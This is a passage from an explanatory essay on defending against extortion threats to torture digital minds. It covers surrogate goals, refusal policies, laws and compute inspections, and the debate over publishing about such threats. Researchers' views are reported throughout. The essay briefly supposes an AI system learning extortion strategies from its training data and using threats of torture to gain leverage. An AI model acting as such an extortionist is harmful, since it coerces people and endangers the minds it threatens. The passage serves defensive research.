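Baumann warns that threateners might punish agents for adopting defences that reduce the threateners' gains. For example, a threatener could announce that it will torture a billion minds if its target ever commits to refusing threats. It would have to threaten real victims, because those are what the target cares about while deciding whether to commit. Baumann doesn't think this rules out such defences, which include valuing the punishment of extortionists for its own sake. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal before these other defences, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, surrogate goals also have the advantage of not harming the threatener, unlike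 a commitment to refuse.

DiGiovanni gives another reason to adopt a surrogate goal early. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that any retaliation will be directed at a surrogate goal it adopts later, has little to lose by demanding too much. If it already has the surrogate goal when it sets its demands, it wants to avoid the threats they might provoke, and so has a reason to demand less.

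B could also refuse threats against real victims slightly more often than threats against its surrogate goal. If it gives in to 50% of threats to scramble the number but only 40% of threats to torture minds, A does better by threatening to scramble the number. However, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence. B would then refuse more of their threats than it otherwise would have, so more real victims might suffer.

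### Laws and control of computing power

Governments already punish many threats. Forethought notes that threatening a crime is often a crime itself, and that most legal systems have some concept of duress, where somebody signs a contract because they had no reasonable alternative. But these laws don't cover every threat that could destroy much of the future's value, which suggests to Moorhouse and MacAskill that drawing the line objectively may be very difficult.

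A court would find it as hard as B does to tell extortion from an ordinary trade. If a company asks for payment to cancel a factory whose digital workers would suffer, its plans could look the same whether or not it ever wanted the factory. A ban broad enough to catch threats presented as business plans would also outlaw useful agreements.

Legislators could avoid part of this problem by making it a crime to torture digital minds. A court would then not have to decide whether a threatener was bargaining, because the threatened act would itself be illegal. The law would also cover sadists and careless employers. It would need some test of which programs can suffer, though, and a threatener could choose minds that fell just outside the legal definition but still mattered to the threat's target.

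Oversight of large computers could help enforce such a law. Nobody on Earth could hide the power needed for a billion victims, but a million would need only a gigawatt, which could pass for the power use of an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would need access to the programs. They would also have to keep their findings confidential, because an official report that a threatener had a working torture program would make its threat more convincing.

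None of this would restrain a power that controls its own star and answers to no court. Other powers would have to agree on a law, detect violations from light-years away and be willing to punish them, which could mean threatening the violator. Laws and inspections therefore look most useful before agents leave the Solar System, when a single authority might still be able to enforce them and set conditions on settling other stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should try hard to prevent threats that could destroy much of the future's value, even if prevention requires sacrifices.

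### Whether to discuss such threats in public

Some researchers worry that writing about these threats makes them more likely. A description of what altruists fear most could help an extortionist, and an AI system might learn the strategy from its training data. Keeping quiet would do little harm if researchers could develop the defences in private.

People who favour open discussion reply that the basic idea is too obvious to keep secret. Religions have threatened unbelievers with eternal torment for millennia, and criminals routinely threaten their victims' families. An AI capable of running billions of minds would hardly need to read about such threats to think of them. Secrecy would also leave the problem to a small group of researchers, whose mistakes few others could correct.

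This reply is strong for the general idea but weaker for details, such as which kinds of suffering would put the most pressure on a particular target. Those details could help a human extortionist or an early AI system less capable than the reply assumes, and most of the defences don't require publishing the details.

Several of the defences do require publicity. A refusal policy deters only those who have heard of it, and a surrogate goal works only if threateners know what it is and believe it is real. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could put good material about safe Pareto improvements in their training data, because he has found that current models mostly reason poorly about them. He is more cautious about a planned benchmark of how well AI systems do this research. By default, the Center on Long-Term Risk will use the benchmark internally and not offer it to companies as a training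 target, because training on it might also improve the models' general conceptual reasoning.
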